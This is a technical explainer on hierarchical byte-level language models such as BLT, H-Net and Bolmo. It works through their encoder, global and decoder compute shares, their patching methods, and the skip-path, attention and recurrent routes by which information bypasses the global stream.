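# How much computation the byte-level encoder and decoder carry outside the global stream of a hierarchical language model

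## What do the byte-level modules do, and what does the global network do?

A hierarchical byte-level language model is a neural network that predicts text one byte at a time but does most of its computing on groups of bytes, which most papers call patches and some call chunks. Its local encoder is a small network that runs on every byte and condenses each patch into a single vector, or list of numbers. The global network is far larger and runs once per patch. The local decoder, also small, predicts the next byte from the global network's output and the most recent bytes. Together, the encoder and decoder are the byte-level modules. The global stream consists of the patch vectors that enter, pass through and leave the global network.

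A byte is a number from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual encoding of text, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Chinese character. Most language models don't read bytes directly. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into words and word fragments (tokens) from a fixed list of some 30,000 to 300,000, and the model predicts the next token. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) observed in *Bolmo* that every leading model still worked this way, and in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) still described the adoption of byte-level models as limited. Tokens have drawbacks, such as hiding spelling from the model. But a text is about four times as long in bytes as in tokens, and hierarchical models group bytes into patches to avoid the extra computation of running a large network at every byte.

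### Layers, parameters and bits per byte

For each position in its input (a byte or a patch), a network keeps a hidden vector, typically one to several thousand numbers that hold the results of its computation so far. A layer updates all of these vectors once. In a transformer, the standard kind of network for text, each layer has two steps. Attention mixes information from the vectors at earlier positions into each vector, with weights that depend on the content, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Layers run one after another, so a network with more layers can perform more successive steps for each prediction. Parameters are the numbers inside the layers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterwards.

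A parameter costs roughly two arithmetic operations each time the network uses it. From this Yu, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *MEGABYTE*, the paper that introduced the early design MegaByte, derive an estimate of the total, which comes to this much per byte of text:

$$\text{operations per byte} \approx 2\left(\frac{m_g}{P} + m_l\right)$$

Here $m_g$ is the number of parameters in the global network, $m_l$ the number in the local one, and $P$ the patch length in bytes. A local parameter is used for every byte and a global parameter only once per patch, so with eight-byte patches a local parameter requires eight times as much computation per byte. This is a strong reason to keep the byte-level modules small. They also account for a larger share of the computation than of the parameters.

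The usual measure of how well such a model predicts is bits per byte (BPB):

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

Bits per byte is calculated over $N$ bytes from the probability the model gave to each byte that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the sum and a probability of 1/256 adds eight, so lower is better. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained a byte-level model with 351 million parameters that scored 0.96 overall and 0.66 on computer code. A conventional model with a tokenizer, trained on the same text, scored 0.60 on code when both models worked from the same stretches of text, but 0.84 when it had to handle longer stretches than it had seen in training. The second figure alone would have made the conventional model look worse than the byte-level model on code, although it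 was clearly better when both used the same stretches.

### From "Magic Flute" to "Mozart"

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Meta released in December 2024, is the most thoroughly documented of these designs. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024) explains the idea behind it with the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first byte of the answer is hard to predict because the model has to single out one composer. After "M", few continuations are plausible, so "ozart" is easy to predict. A large network's computation is therefore useful for predicting the "M" but would mostly be wasted on the next five letters.

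Suppose the model has read the question and the space after it, one patch ends with that space, and the next will be exactly "Mozart". (BLT might well divide the name differently. In the paper's example, "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is one patch and the rest of the name is another.) The computation then goes as follows.

1. **Embedding.** A table with 256 rows turns each byte into a vector. BLT adds further vectors from a hash n-gram table, a large lookup table with entries for the strings of three to eight bytes that end at the current byte.
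2. **Local encoder.** One or a few transformer layers mix each byte's vector with those of the bytes before it, up to 512 back, and across patch boundaries. The encoder then pools the bytes of each patch. It forms a first version of the patch vector from the largest values among their vectors, and refines it through cross-attention, a form of attention in which one set of vectors draws on another. In this case the patch vector draws only on the bytes of its own patch.
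3. **Global network.** The patch vectors of the question pass through a few dozen layers, where each patch can draw on all the earlier ones in the document. One output vector per patch comes out. If the design works as intended, whatever amounts to "the composer was Mozart" should be present in the output for the last patch of the question.
4. **Local decoder.** The decoder starts from the encoder's byte vectors, which reach it by a skip path, a connection around the global network. In every layer each byte position first takes in a global output by cross-attention and then mixes with the bytes before it. The last layer yields a probability for each of the 256 possible next bytes, and "M" comes out on top.

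For the "o" the decoder runs again, and the global network does not. The rule, as Kallini and colleagues state it, is that each byte position uses the global output of the previous patch, except for the last byte of a patch, which uses the output of its own. The exception makes sense because the last position of one patch predicts the first byte of the next. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026), in *Scratchpad Patching*, write the same rule as a formula for a model that adds the two sources together, where BLT uses cross-attention:

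$$u_n = x_n + \begin{cases} \tilde z_{\ell} & \text{if byte } n \text{ is the last of patch } \ell \\ \tilde z_{\ell-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The decoder's input $u_n$ at byte $n$ is the encoder's vector $x_n$ plus the most recent global output $\tilde z$ that the model can use without looking ahead. In the example, all six letters of "Mozart" depend on the same global output, which was computed before the "M" appeared. The global network processes the name only after the "t", when the patch closes. This delay, which Zheng and colleagues call patch lag, grows with the length of the patch.

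The decoder has to do some work that the global network cannot do. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the next word is "cat" or "dog" with equal probability. A model that predicted all three letters independently from the global output would also produce "cag" and "dot". The local decoder avoids this because it conditions on the letters already written, so after "c" it continues with "at". In such a case the global output represents both words, and the decoder chooses between them at the first letter, after the global network has run.

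The later bytes of a patch can also be hard to predict. Yu and colleagues found that MegaByte's prediction loss rose towards the end of each patch, and attributed this to the weaker local network. Because MegaByte's patches contain a fixed number of bytes, a new word can start partway through one, and the decoder must then predict the word's first letter from a global output that is several bytes old.

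### Where to cut

Fixed-length cutting is the simplest method, and Maliyawala and Lisal still use it, with four-byte patches. Pagnoni and colleagues object that it uses a full run of the global network on a patch of blank space in code, the same as on a patch of dense material such as mathematics, and that it splits the same word differently in different places.

The second method, which Slagle proposed in *SpaceByte* (2024), cuts at spaces. It runs the global layers after any "spacelike" byte that does not follow another one, where spacelike means roughly anything other than a letter, a digit or the continuation of a multi-byte character. With equal training compute, SpaceByte reached 1.009 BPB on English books, against 1.112 for a simplified version with fixed six-byte patches. But the rule is crude. In "Flute? Mozart", it cuts after the question mark and not after the space, so the global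 layers run just before the model predicts the space, one byte before the harder prediction of the "M".

BLT itself cuts by predicted uncertainty. A separate small language model, the entropy model, estimates at every position how open the next byte is:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}) \log p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

The sum runs over all possible byte values $v$, and $p_e$ is the entropy model's probability. (The BLT paper prints the formula without its minus sign.) $H$ is high when many bytes are about equally likely. A new patch begins where $H$ exceeds a threshold or, in a variant, where it rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. Generation requires computing $H$ before the next byte exists, which is possible because $H$ depends only on earlier bytes. BLT typically starts a new patch, and runs the global network again, about every four bytes.

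The entropy model is a separate transformer, usually with 100 million parameters, 14 layers and a context of 512 bytes. It supplies the main model only with patch boundaries, which determine how often the global network runs. Pagnoni and colleagues show a multiple-choice question in which one phrase occurs four times. The entropy model divides the phrase into many patches at its first occurrence but hardly divides it afterwards, because repeated text is predictable. The byte-level modules then process long stretches between runs of the global network. Pagnoni and colleagues concede that this may be undesirable for reasoning, and for their large training run they reset the entropy model's context at each new line. Unfamiliar text causes the opposite problem, very short patches. In *From Characters to Tokens*, Dolga, Maystre and colleagues (2025) applied entropy patching to a Chinese corpus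 that the entropy model had not trained on, and the patches averaged 1.66 bytes, about half a character. They prefer to take the boundaries from an existing tokenizer.

A network can also learn to place the boundaries as it trains. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces H-Net, in which a small routing module compares the encoder's vectors for neighbouring bytes and starts a new patch where they differ enough. Training pushes the module towards a target patch length but doesn't give it example boundaries to copy.

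The choice of patching method may matter less than Slagle's numbers suggest. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt four kinds of patching inside one shared model of about 2 billion parameters and let the global network run extra times within a patch wherever the next byte was uncertain. The differences between the methods became much smaller, and fixed-length patches became competitive. They suspect that the older models suffered mainly from too little computation at hard-to-predict bytes, and less from badly placed patch boundaries.

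### The line of designs

MegaByte established the use of a large global network with a small local one to predict bytes in fixed patches, though the 2022 Hourglass Transformer had already shortened sequences in a similar way. SpaceByte added a local network before the global layers. BLT added the entropy model, the hash n-gram table and cross-attention, and its paper reported results on par with Llama 3, Meta's tokenizer-based model, at equal training compute and up to 8 billion parameters. H-Net came from Carnegie Mellon University and Cartesia AI. Bolmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from a trained tokenizer-based model, keeps its main body as the global network and trains new byte-level modules around it. Minixhofer and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Bolmo beat a BLT of the same size by 16.5 percentage points on science and mathematics tasks.

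| Design | Date | Where a patch ends | Usual patch length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaByte | May 2023 | after a fixed number of bytes | 8 |
| SpaceByte | 2024 | after a space or similar byte | about 6 (books, papers) or 8 (code) |
| BLT | December 2024 | before a byte that is hard to predict | 4.5 to 8, by model |
| H-Net | July 2025 | where a learned router finds a change | 4.5 to 5 |
| Bolmo | December 2025 | where the original tokenizer would cut | about 4.4 (arithmetic) |

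The byte-level modules vary more than the common outline suggests. MegaByte has essentially no encoder network and concatenates the byte embeddings of each patch. The encoder of Maliyawala and Lisal has no attention, so each patch vector depends only on its own four bytes. H-Net and Bolmo build their byte-level modules mainly from recurrent layers, which carry a running summary forward through the text instead of looking back at individual bytes as attention does. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) still follows the common outline of an encoder, a main language model, a boundary predictor and a decoder, and treats BLT and H-Net as variants of one design.

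The global stream is the natural place to start when checking on such a model through its hidden vectors, because it belongs to the largest network and is several times shorter than the text. In the Mozart example, reading it would probably be enough, since the composer should show up there and the decoder only has to spell the name. It is an open question whether this holds in general, or whether the byte-level modules can do important work that never appears in the global stream.

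## How large are the byte-level modules in models that have been built?

The size of the byte-level modules limits what they can do outside the global network, but the limit depends on the measure of size. The number of layers limits how many successive steps a module can take on one byte, and the number of parameters limits how much it can store. The share of compute per byte is the fraction of the model's arithmetic that the modules perform. In the 8-billion-parameter BLT, the byte-level modules have 18% of the layers and perform about 9% of the computation, but hold only 2% of the parameters (arithmetic).

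### BLT 8B worked through

Pagnoni and colleagues give the dimensions of BLT at five sizes. In the largest, 8B, the encoder has 1 layer and 20 million parameters, the global network has 32 layers and 6.4 billion parameters, and the decoder has 6 layers and 120 million parameters. The width, or the number of values in each hidden vector, is 1,280 in the byte-level layers and 4,096 in the global layers.

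Parameters grow with the square of the width. In a transformer layer of width $w$, attention uses four matrices of $w \times w$ numbers. The feed-forward step enlarges each vector to four times its width and shrinks it again, which takes another $8w^2$. For $l$ layers that makes

$$m \approx 12\, l\, w^2$$

For BLT 8B, the formula gives 19.7 million parameters for the encoder, 6,442 million for the global network and 118 million for the decoder, which agrees with the rounded figures in the paper. It also matches the paper's figures for the other four sizes, except that it gives 1.26 billion for the global network of the 1B model and the paper gives 1 billion. The published counts therefore seem to include only the ordinary transformer layers, and not the cross-attention between bytes and patches or the lookup tables.

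By this count, the byte-level modules hold 138 million of the model's 6,580 million parameters, which works out to 2.1%. A single global layer has 201 million, more than all seven byte-level layers combined.

Their share of the computation is larger. It is the local part of Yu and colleagues' estimate of operations per byte, divided by the total:

$$\text{local share} = \frac{m_l}{m_g/P + m_l} = \frac{138}{6442/4.5 + 138} = \frac{138}{1432 + 138} \approx 0.09$$

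The patch length of 4.5 bytes is the average in BLT's large training run. For the benchmark tests, Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the entropy threshold after training. This shortened the patches and made the global network run more often, so the local share was somewhat below 9%. At the other end of the range, the 400M model has 57 million local parameters and 472 million global ones, and the same calculation gives a local share of 35%.

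Including cross-attention changes these numbers slightly. The encoder layer and each decoder layer have a cross-attention block, and by the paper's formulas for computation, the seven blocks in the 8B model add as much work per byte as another 43 million local parameters would. Ordinary attention also takes computation that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because it compares every position with earlier ones. Most of this is in the global network, where a position can attend to about 3,600 patches, compared with 512 bytes in a byte-level layer. With both included, the local share is about 11% at 8B and 39% at 400M (arithmetic).

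The lookup tables add almost no computation, but they add many parameters. Minixhofer and colleagues, who include the tables, count 10.55 billion parameters for what appears to be the same BLT model.

### Ten models compared

The table below uses the simple sum without cross-attention for every model except LOCAL64 (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026), for which it uses the paper's own operation count. "Local" means the encoder and decoder together. All shares are calculated, as are the parameter splits for SpaceByte, H-Net and Bolmo.

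| Model | Layers (encoder + global + decoder) | Width (local / global) | Parameters (local / global) | Local share of parameters | Bytes per patch | Local share of compute per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT 400M | 1 + 24 + 7 | 768 / 1,280 | 57M / 470M | 11% | 4.5 | 35% |
| BLT 1B | 1 + 25 + 9 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 125M / 1.3B | 9% | 4.5 | 31% |
| BLT 2B | 1 + 26 + 9 | 1,024 / 2,560 | 125M / 2.0B | 6% | 4.5 | 22% |
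| BLT 4B | 1 + 36 + 9 | 1,024 / 3,072 | 125M / 4.1B | 3% | 4.5 | 12% |
| BLT 8B | 1 + 32 + 6 | 1,280 / 4,096 | 140M / 6.4B | 2% | 4.5 | 9% |
| SpaceByte (rebuilt) | 8 + 16 + 8 | 768 / 1,536 | 113M / 453M | 20% | 6.0 | 60% |
| H-Net Large | 4 + 22 + 4 | 1,024 / 1,536 | 54M / 623M | 8% | 4.8 | 29% |
| H-Net XL | 4 + 24 + 4 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 54M / 1.2B | 4% | 4.7 | 17% |
| Bolmo 7B | 1 + 32 + 4 | 4,096 / 4,096 | 0.67B / 6.5B | 9% | 4.4 | about 30% |
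| LOCAL64 | 0 + 26 + 2 | 1,024 / 1,024 | 24M / 327M | 7% | 4.0 | 21% |

Minixhofer and colleagues also list a Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformer with 7.19 billion parameters, but give only the total.

### Larger models and longer patches

Within the BLT family, the local share falls steadily as the models grow. Pagnoni and colleagues write that the local parameters only roughly double while the total grows twentyfold, from 400 million to 8 billion. The twentyfold figure seems to come from the models' names. The paper's own parameter counts imply that the local parameters grow 2.4 times and the total about 12 times, so the local share still falls, but by less than the quoted figures suggest.

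The modules also don't grow steadily with model size. The 1B, 2B and 4B models have an encoder and decoder of identical dimensions, so the entire drop from 31% to 12% comes from enlarging the global network. At 8B the byte-level layers are wider, but the decoder has only six of them, compared with nine in the smaller models, so the largest BLT has the shallowest byte-level modules of the five.

Longer patches raise the local share again, because they save computation only in the global network. If BLT 8B kept its dimensions and its patches grew from 4.5 to 6 bytes, the local share would rise from 9% to 11%, and at 8 bytes it would be 15% (calculated). Pagnoni and colleagues also gave the encoder three layers instead of one in their experiments with eight-byte patches, which would raise the share to 18% at the 8B dimensions.

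The local modules and the global model do equal amounts of computation when the patch length equals the ratio of global to local parameters. That length is 47 bytes for BLT 8B and only about 8 bytes for the 400M model (calculated from the parameter counts). An average patch length of 47 bytes would be extreme, but individual patches can be far longer than average in repetitive text, which entropy patching hardly divides. The local share of computation is higher in such passages than the 9% average for ordinary text.

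Designers can also spend the saved computation on a larger global network, as Pagnoni and colleagues propose. The byte-level modules' share of the computation then need not rise. If the patches become twice as long and the global network twice as large, $m_g/P$ stays the same and so does the local share. Their comparison at a fixed compute budget shows how much computation the byte-level modules use in practice. Tokens in Llama 2, Meta's older tokenizer-based model, average 3.7 bytes. If only the global network used computation, eight-byte patches would allow a network 8/3.7, or about 2.2, times as large for the same computation per byte. The BLT models that fit the budget had 760 million parameters against Llama 2's 470 million, and 6.6 billion against 3.6 billion, ratios of about 1.6 and 1.8 (the paper prints the second as 1.7). Pagnoni and colleagues attribute the higher ratio at the larger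 size to the byte-level modules' declining share of the computation.

### SpaceByte and H-Net

Hwang and colleagues rebuilt SpaceByte to compare it with H-Net. They acknowledge that their copy isn't fully faithful because its learning rates differ from Slagle's. It has eight transformer layers before the global network, sixteen in it and eight after it, so half of its layers run on every byte. These byte-level layers are half as wide as the global ones and hold a fifth of the model's parameters. But at six bytes per patch they perform 60% of the arithmetic, so this model doesn't fit the usual picture in which the global network does most of the computing.

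That result is surprising, but the estimate behind it is probably close. With attention included, the dimensions of the rebuilt SpaceByte imply 0.41 billion operations per byte (arithmetic). Hwang and colleagues gave all their models of this scale the same compute budget as a tokenizer-based transformer, for which Minixhofer and colleagues quote 0.42 billion operations per byte.

H-Net's byte-level encoder and decoder have four layers each, whatever the model's size. The global network has 22 layers at the Large scale (the scale of the rebuilt SpaceByte) and 24 at the next scale, XL. Hwang and colleagues could make the encoder and decoder shallower than SpaceByte's because they built them from Mamba-2 layers, a recurrent type they consider more efficient and better suited to compressing fine-grained input.

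Hwang and colleagues report only H-Net's total parameters, but the split can be estimated from MambaByte, one of their comparison models. MambaByte has no patches and consists of 28 Mamba-2 layers of the same width as H-Net's outer layers. It has 190 million parameters, or 6.8 million per layer, compared with 12.6 million for a transformer layer of that width. H-Net's eight outer Mamba-2 layers would therefore have 54 million. Adding the global network gives 677 million at the Large scale, compared with the reported 680 million, and 1.26 billion at XL, compared with the reported 1.3 billion.

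The cleanest comparison is with SpaceByte++, an intermediate model that kept SpaceByte's compute budget and its rule of cutting at spaces but adopted the 4 + 4 Mamba-2 layers. The compute saved allowed 28 global layers instead of 16. The local share of the computation fell from 60% to 29% (arithmetic), and predictions improved. The share at a given scale therefore depends largely on design. Hwang and colleagues expect that a more careful allocation of layers would improve H-Net further.

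H-Net also comes in a two-stage version, in which the main network is itself an H-Net. At the XL scale, the outermost networks again have four Mamba-2 layers each. The two middle networks each have one transformer layer and four Mamba-2 layers, and run on small patches with a target length of three bytes. The innermost network runs once every 6.9 bytes. If the small patches do average three bytes, the outermost networks perform about 17% of the computation and the middle ones another 19% (arithmetic). Someone who reads only the innermost vectors would then be studying a network that performs less than two thirds of the computation, even though the outermost networks, the only ones that run on individual bytes, are no larger than in the one-stage model.

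### Bolmo and LOCAL64

Bolmo doesn't fit the trend that BLT suggests. It is about as large as BLT 8B and has five byte-level layers instead of seven, but its byte-level modules do about 30% of the computation because they are as wide as the global network, at 4,096. By calculation from the dimensions that Minixhofer and colleagues list, each of the five layers has roughly 135 million parameters, about seven times as many as a byte-level layer in BLT 8B.

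Minixhofer and colleagues first tried narrower modules for Bolmo but abandoned them. Bolmo's encoder has to produce patch vectors that can replace the original model's token vectors, which vary in nearly all of their 4,096 dimensions. If an encoder has width 1,024 and a linear layer expands its output to 4,096, the results stay within a 1,024-dimensional part of that space. BLT avoids this strict limit by joining several narrow vectors into one wide one, but Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that this may still restrict what the encoder can express.

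They made the opposite choice on depth, giving the encoder one layer and the decoder four. The encoder needs only one because it also receives vectors from the original model's token table, and they report that a larger encoder without the table generally does as well. Computation and stored vectors can therefore partly replace each other, so a small encoder doesn't prove that the input needs little processing. The decoder is deeper because they found no practical way to reuse the output table the same way.

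The table's global figures for Bolmo are inferred by arithmetic from parameter counts. Bolmo 7B starts from Olmo 3 7B, drops the output table and adds the byte-level modules, for a net increase of about 330 million parameters. This implies that Olmo 3's input and output tables have about 0.4 billion parameters each, leaving about 6.5 billion of its 7.30 billion for the global network, which corresponds to 32 layers at this width.

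The byte-level modules' share of operations can also differ from their share of running time. When Minixhofer and colleagues compared candidate designs for these modules, the number of operations explained only about 65% of the variation in measured speed. Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second and Olmo 3 about 150, with the same number of bytes per step. These speeds imply that replacing the token tables with byte-level modules added about a fifth to the time per byte, less than one might expect from the modules' 30% share of the operations.

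LOCAL64 has the fewest byte-level layers of the ten. Its encoder is a feed-forward step with 4.5 million parameters, which the table counts as zero layers. Its decoder has two layers and 19.4 million parameters. Maliyawala and Lisal calculate 177 million operations per byte for the global network and 39 million for the decoder, a local share of 18%. They leave out the encoder because the tokenizer-based model they compare with has no counterpart. Including it raises the share to 21% (arithmetic). The parameter-only sum used for the other models would have given 22%, so it is accurate enough at least in this case.

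### BLT's separate patching model

The BLT figures exclude the entropy model, which determines where patches begin. It has 100 million parameters, nearly as many as the encoder and decoder of BLT 8B combined, and 14 layers, twice their total. Pagnoni and colleagues give it a width of 512, but 14 layers of that width would have only 44 million parameters by the formula that fits all their other networks. The same formula gives 99 million for a width of 768, so the printed width may be an error.

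The entropy model, which serves as the patcher, can reasonably be left out. Hugging Face's *Byte Latent Transformer (BLT)*, the documentation for a public implementation, describes BLT as two separately trained models, a patcher and a main model. The main model receives only patch boundaries from the patcher, and during training a preprocessing step produces these while the data is loading. Pagnoni and colleagues estimate BLT's computation with a formula that has no term for the entropy model.

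During generation, however, the entropy model must run on every new byte. Counting it as a byte-level module would raise the local share from 9% to 14% at 8B, and from 35% to 60% at 400M (arithmetic). These figures assume the standard 100-million-parameter version, but a smaller one might be enough. Pagnoni and colleagues found diminishing returns above 50 million parameters, and note that a lookup table can replace an entropy model with a short enough context. None of the other designs in the table needs a separate patching model.

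## By which routes can information pass around the global network?

The byte-level modules could do work that never appears in the global stream only if information can reach the output without passing through the global network. BLT, H-Net and Bolmo all allow this. A skip path takes the encoder's vectors straight to the decoder. Inside both modules, attention or a recurrent state carries information from one patch to later ones. Every byte the model generates also becomes part of its input.

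The modules are connected in one direction, so the global network receives the encoder's output but nothing directly from the decoder. The decoder can reuse what it computes at one byte when it processes later bytes, but that result can reach the global network only by affecting the bytes the model writes.

### Skip paths

Hwang and colleagues define the input to H-Net's decoder as a sum:

$$z = \text{Dechunk}(\hat z, p) + \text{Linear}(\hat x)$$

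Here $\hat x$ denotes the encoder's byte vectors, $\hat z$ the global network's outputs, and $p$ the boundary scores that the routing module assigns to the bytes. Dechunk repeats each global output at every byte until the next patch begins. Linear is a learned matrix, and the second term is the skip path.

Before repeating the global outputs, Dechunk smooths them:

$$\bar z_t = P_t\, \hat z_t + (1 - P_t)\, \bar z_{t-1}$$

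$P_t$ is the boundary score of patch $t$. If it is close to 1, the decoder gets the newest global output almost unchanged. At 0.5, the lowest score that still starts a patch, earlier patches contribute half the weight in the vector the decoder gets. The routing module computes these scores from the encoder's vectors, so the byte-level side also influences the mixture of global outputs the decoder receives.

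H-Net depends heavily on its skip path because it passes the global network only the encoder's vector for the first byte of each patch. At 4.7 bytes per patch, this leaves out nearly four fifths of the byte vectors, which can reach the decoder directly only by the skip path. The encoder's recurrent layers can still carry information from these vectors into the next one that enters the global network. Hwang and colleagues also tried pooling all the vectors of a patch, which worked no better. They conclude that the encoder learns to compress the necessary context into the vectors at the boundaries.

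Bolmo uses almost the same sum, without the smoothing, and takes its patch vector from the last byte of a patch. BLT gives the encoder's vectors a more central place. Pagnoni and colleagues describe a decoder that works as follows, in condensed notation:

$$D_0 = h, \qquad B_l = D_{l-1} + \text{CrossAttn}_l(D_{l-1}, o), \qquad D_l = \text{Layer}_l(B_l)$$

Here $h$ stands for the encoder's last byte vectors, $o$ for the global outputs, and $\text{Layer}_l$ for an ordinary transformer layer. Each step adds to the existing vectors instead of replacing them, so the encoder's contribution can persist to the end.

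The skip path also carries what the encoder reads from its lookup tables, which are the hash n-gram table in BLT and the original model's token table in Bolmo. It can't carry the results of much processing, because the encoder has only one layer in BLT 8B and Bolmo, and four in H-Net.

### Balancing the skip path against the global output

In a modern transformer each layer adds its result to the hidden vector, and the vector tends to grow from layer to layer. The global network has many more layers than the encoder, so its output would be much larger, and in a sum the larger vector dominates. Hwang and colleagues wanted to prevent this because the decoder needs the encoder's fine detail to turn patches back into bytes. They therefore end each network with a normalization step that brings vectors to a similar size:

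$$\text{RMSNorm}(v) = g \odot \frac{v}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w} v_i^2}}$$

The step divides a vector $v$ of width $w$ by its typical magnitude and multiplies each entry by a learned factor in $g$.

A second difficulty is that the encoder's vectors serve both as input to the global network and as detail for the decoder, and the best vector for one may not suit the other. Hwang and colleagues considered putting a learned matrix on the skip path, on the input to the global network, or on both. Matrices on both performed worse despite the extra parameters, and training went less well with a matrix only on the global input. They kept only the matrix on the skip path, which leaves the training signal through the global network undisturbed.

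They also initialize the skip path close to zero, so at the start of training nearly everything the decoder receives comes from the global network. They want the model to learn to use the global network's depth, with the skip path as a complement. Earlier versions of H-Net needed this initialization, but Hwang and colleagues think it may matter less now that the outer layers have their own learning rates. Training can enlarge the skip path's matrix by any amount that improves predictions, so its starting value is weak evidence about how much a finished model relies on the skip path.

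### The cost of removing a skip path

Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Pagnoni and colleagues report a model trained without its skip path. Deleting the path would be a poor test of what it contributes, because H-Net's decoder would then receive the same vector at every byte of a patch and have no information about the letters already written in that patch. If "cat" and "dog" were both likely, it would risk mixing them into "cag" or "dot". A fairer test would replace the encoder's vectors on that path with plain embeddings of the current byte. The decoder could still spell, but would lose the context that the encoder had gathered.

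The closest comparison for H-Net is between two models that both split text at spaces. SpaceByte++ scored 0.760 BPB at the Large scale and 0.733 at XL. A version with H-Net's normalization, skip-path matrix and learning rates scored 0.755 and 0.726. The gains are small and come from three changes made together. They also concern how well the skip path works, not how much the model would lose without it.

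Pagnoni and colleagues tested the opposite connection, from the global network to the decoder, in a 1-billion-parameter BLT. On text like its training data, the model scored 0.846 BPB with cross-attention in every decoder layer, 0.861 with cross-attention only in the first decoder layer, and 0.866 with no cross-attention in either the encoder or the decoder. The decoder evidently benefits from attending to the global output at each layer, but these results don't measure how much the skip path contributes.

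### Attention across patch borders

BLT's encoder uses a 512-byte attention window that can cross patch borders but not document borders. The decoder's layers use a window of the same size, and Pagnoni and colleagues do not say that it is restricted to a single patch.

Stacking layers extends the reach, because a vector that one layer has updated may already contain information from 512 bytes earlier. For $l$ layers with window $w$, the furthest reach is

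$$R \approx l \times w = 6 \times 512 = 3{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

in the decoder of BLT 8B (arithmetic). This corresponds to about 680 patches, or some 500 English words. The encoder's layer adds another 512 bytes. The smaller BLT models with nine decoder layers reach about 4,600 bytes, so the largest model has the shortest reach of the five. In BLT's large training run the sequences averaged 16,000 bytes, and for anything older than a few thousand bytes the global network is the only internal route.

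The full 3,000 bytes are a theoretical maximum. To cover that distance, information would have to make six successive jumps, a vector at each stop would have to preserve it, and the decoder would have no layers left to process it. A more realistic distance for information that the decoder still has to process is a single jump of 512 bytes, which is roughly 85 words, or several sentences.

Attention has detailed access to earlier bytes within its window. For each byte, a layer stores a key, used to determine how relevant the byte is, and a value, which the layer passes on. If both are as wide as the layer, as the paper's formulas for computation imply, one decoder layer of BLT 8B can use 1.3 million stored numbers at any time, and all six layers together can use 7.9 million (arithmetic).

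The version of SpaceByte that Hwang and colleagues rebuilt has a decoder with a longer reach. Its eight layers each have a window of 1,024 bytes, for a theoretical reach of 8,192 bytes. This is the full length of its training sequences, so no part of the text is strictly out of its range.

### Recurrent state

H-Net's Mamba-2 layers and Bolmo's mLSTM layers have no window. They keep a matrix of fixed size, the state, and update it at every byte. In simplified form, both work like this:

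$$S_t = f_t\, S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The layer stores the content $v_t$ under the key $k_t$, which works like an address, and retrieves content with the query $q_t$. It computes all three from the current byte's vector, along with a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state the layer keeps.

An item fades but never drops out of range. If $f_t$ is always 0.99, 5% of an item is left after 300 bytes. If it is always 0.999, that takes 3,000 bytes. Since $f_t$ depends on the input, a trained layer can in principle retain an item for much longer by keeping $f_t$ close to 1.

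Minixhofer and colleagues report that each mLSTM layer in Bolmo has 16 heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), each with a 256 by 128 state matrix. Multiplying these dimensions gives 524,288 numbers per layer and 2.1 million across the decoder's four layers, as many as in 512 patch vectors. This state is smaller than the store of keys and values in BLT's decoder, but BLT discards each entry after 512 bytes.

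Recurrent storage is also less exact. A head with keys of 128 numbers can keep at most 128 items perfectly separate, and beyond that they start to interfere with one another. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent models are more efficient but retrieve information less precisely. Such a state could plausibly hold a name or a general topic for thousands of bytes, but probably not a long passage that the model must reproduce word for word.

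H-Net benefits a good deal from the Mamba-2 layers in its encoder and decoder. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the four layers in each module with two transformer layers, which have about the same number of parameters, the model made the worst predictions of the four combinations they tried, although it used more computation. Mamba-2 layers were also better when the input consisted of tokens instead of bytes, and Hwang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the layers' ability to compress. In the encoder, this compression helps the global network because it puts more of the preceding text into each patch vector. The decoder's state doesn't reach the global network, so it helps only the decoder.

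### Bytes written and read back in

Once the decoder has chosen a byte, the encoder processes it as new input:

$$x_{n+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid d_n), \qquad \hat x_{n+1} = \text{Encoder}(x_1, \dots, x_{n+1})$$

Here $d_n$ is the decoder's final vector at byte $n$. The decoder's computations can reach the encoder and the global network only when the model reads back the bytes it has written.

Written text is a very narrow route. A patch of 4.5 bytes holds 36 bits, and most of those aren't free because the text has to make sense. H-Net XL scores 0.728 bits per byte on educational web text. If its probabilities are about as spread out when it writes as they are on that text, each patch of 4.7 bytes leaves only about 3.4 bits undecided (0.728 × 4.7). But written text doesn't fade while it remains in the context, and people can read it.

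### How wide is the bypass?

The number of values that the skip path carries per patch is the patch length times the width of the byte-level layers. Dividing this by the width of the global network gives a simple comparison:

$$\text{width ratio} = \frac{P \times w_{\text{local}}}{w_{\text{global}}}$$

The byte-level channel around the global network is wider than the global stream in BLT 8B, H-Net XL and Bolmo, even though the byte-level modules may be small. In BLT 8B, the byte level carries 4.5 × 1,280 = 5,760 numbers per patch and the global stream carries 4,096, a ratio of 1.4. In H-Net XL, the figures are about 4,800 and 2,048, a ratio of 2.4. In Bolmo, both levels have the same width, so the ratio equals the patch length of 4.4. These ratios are calculated from the models' widths and patch lengths.

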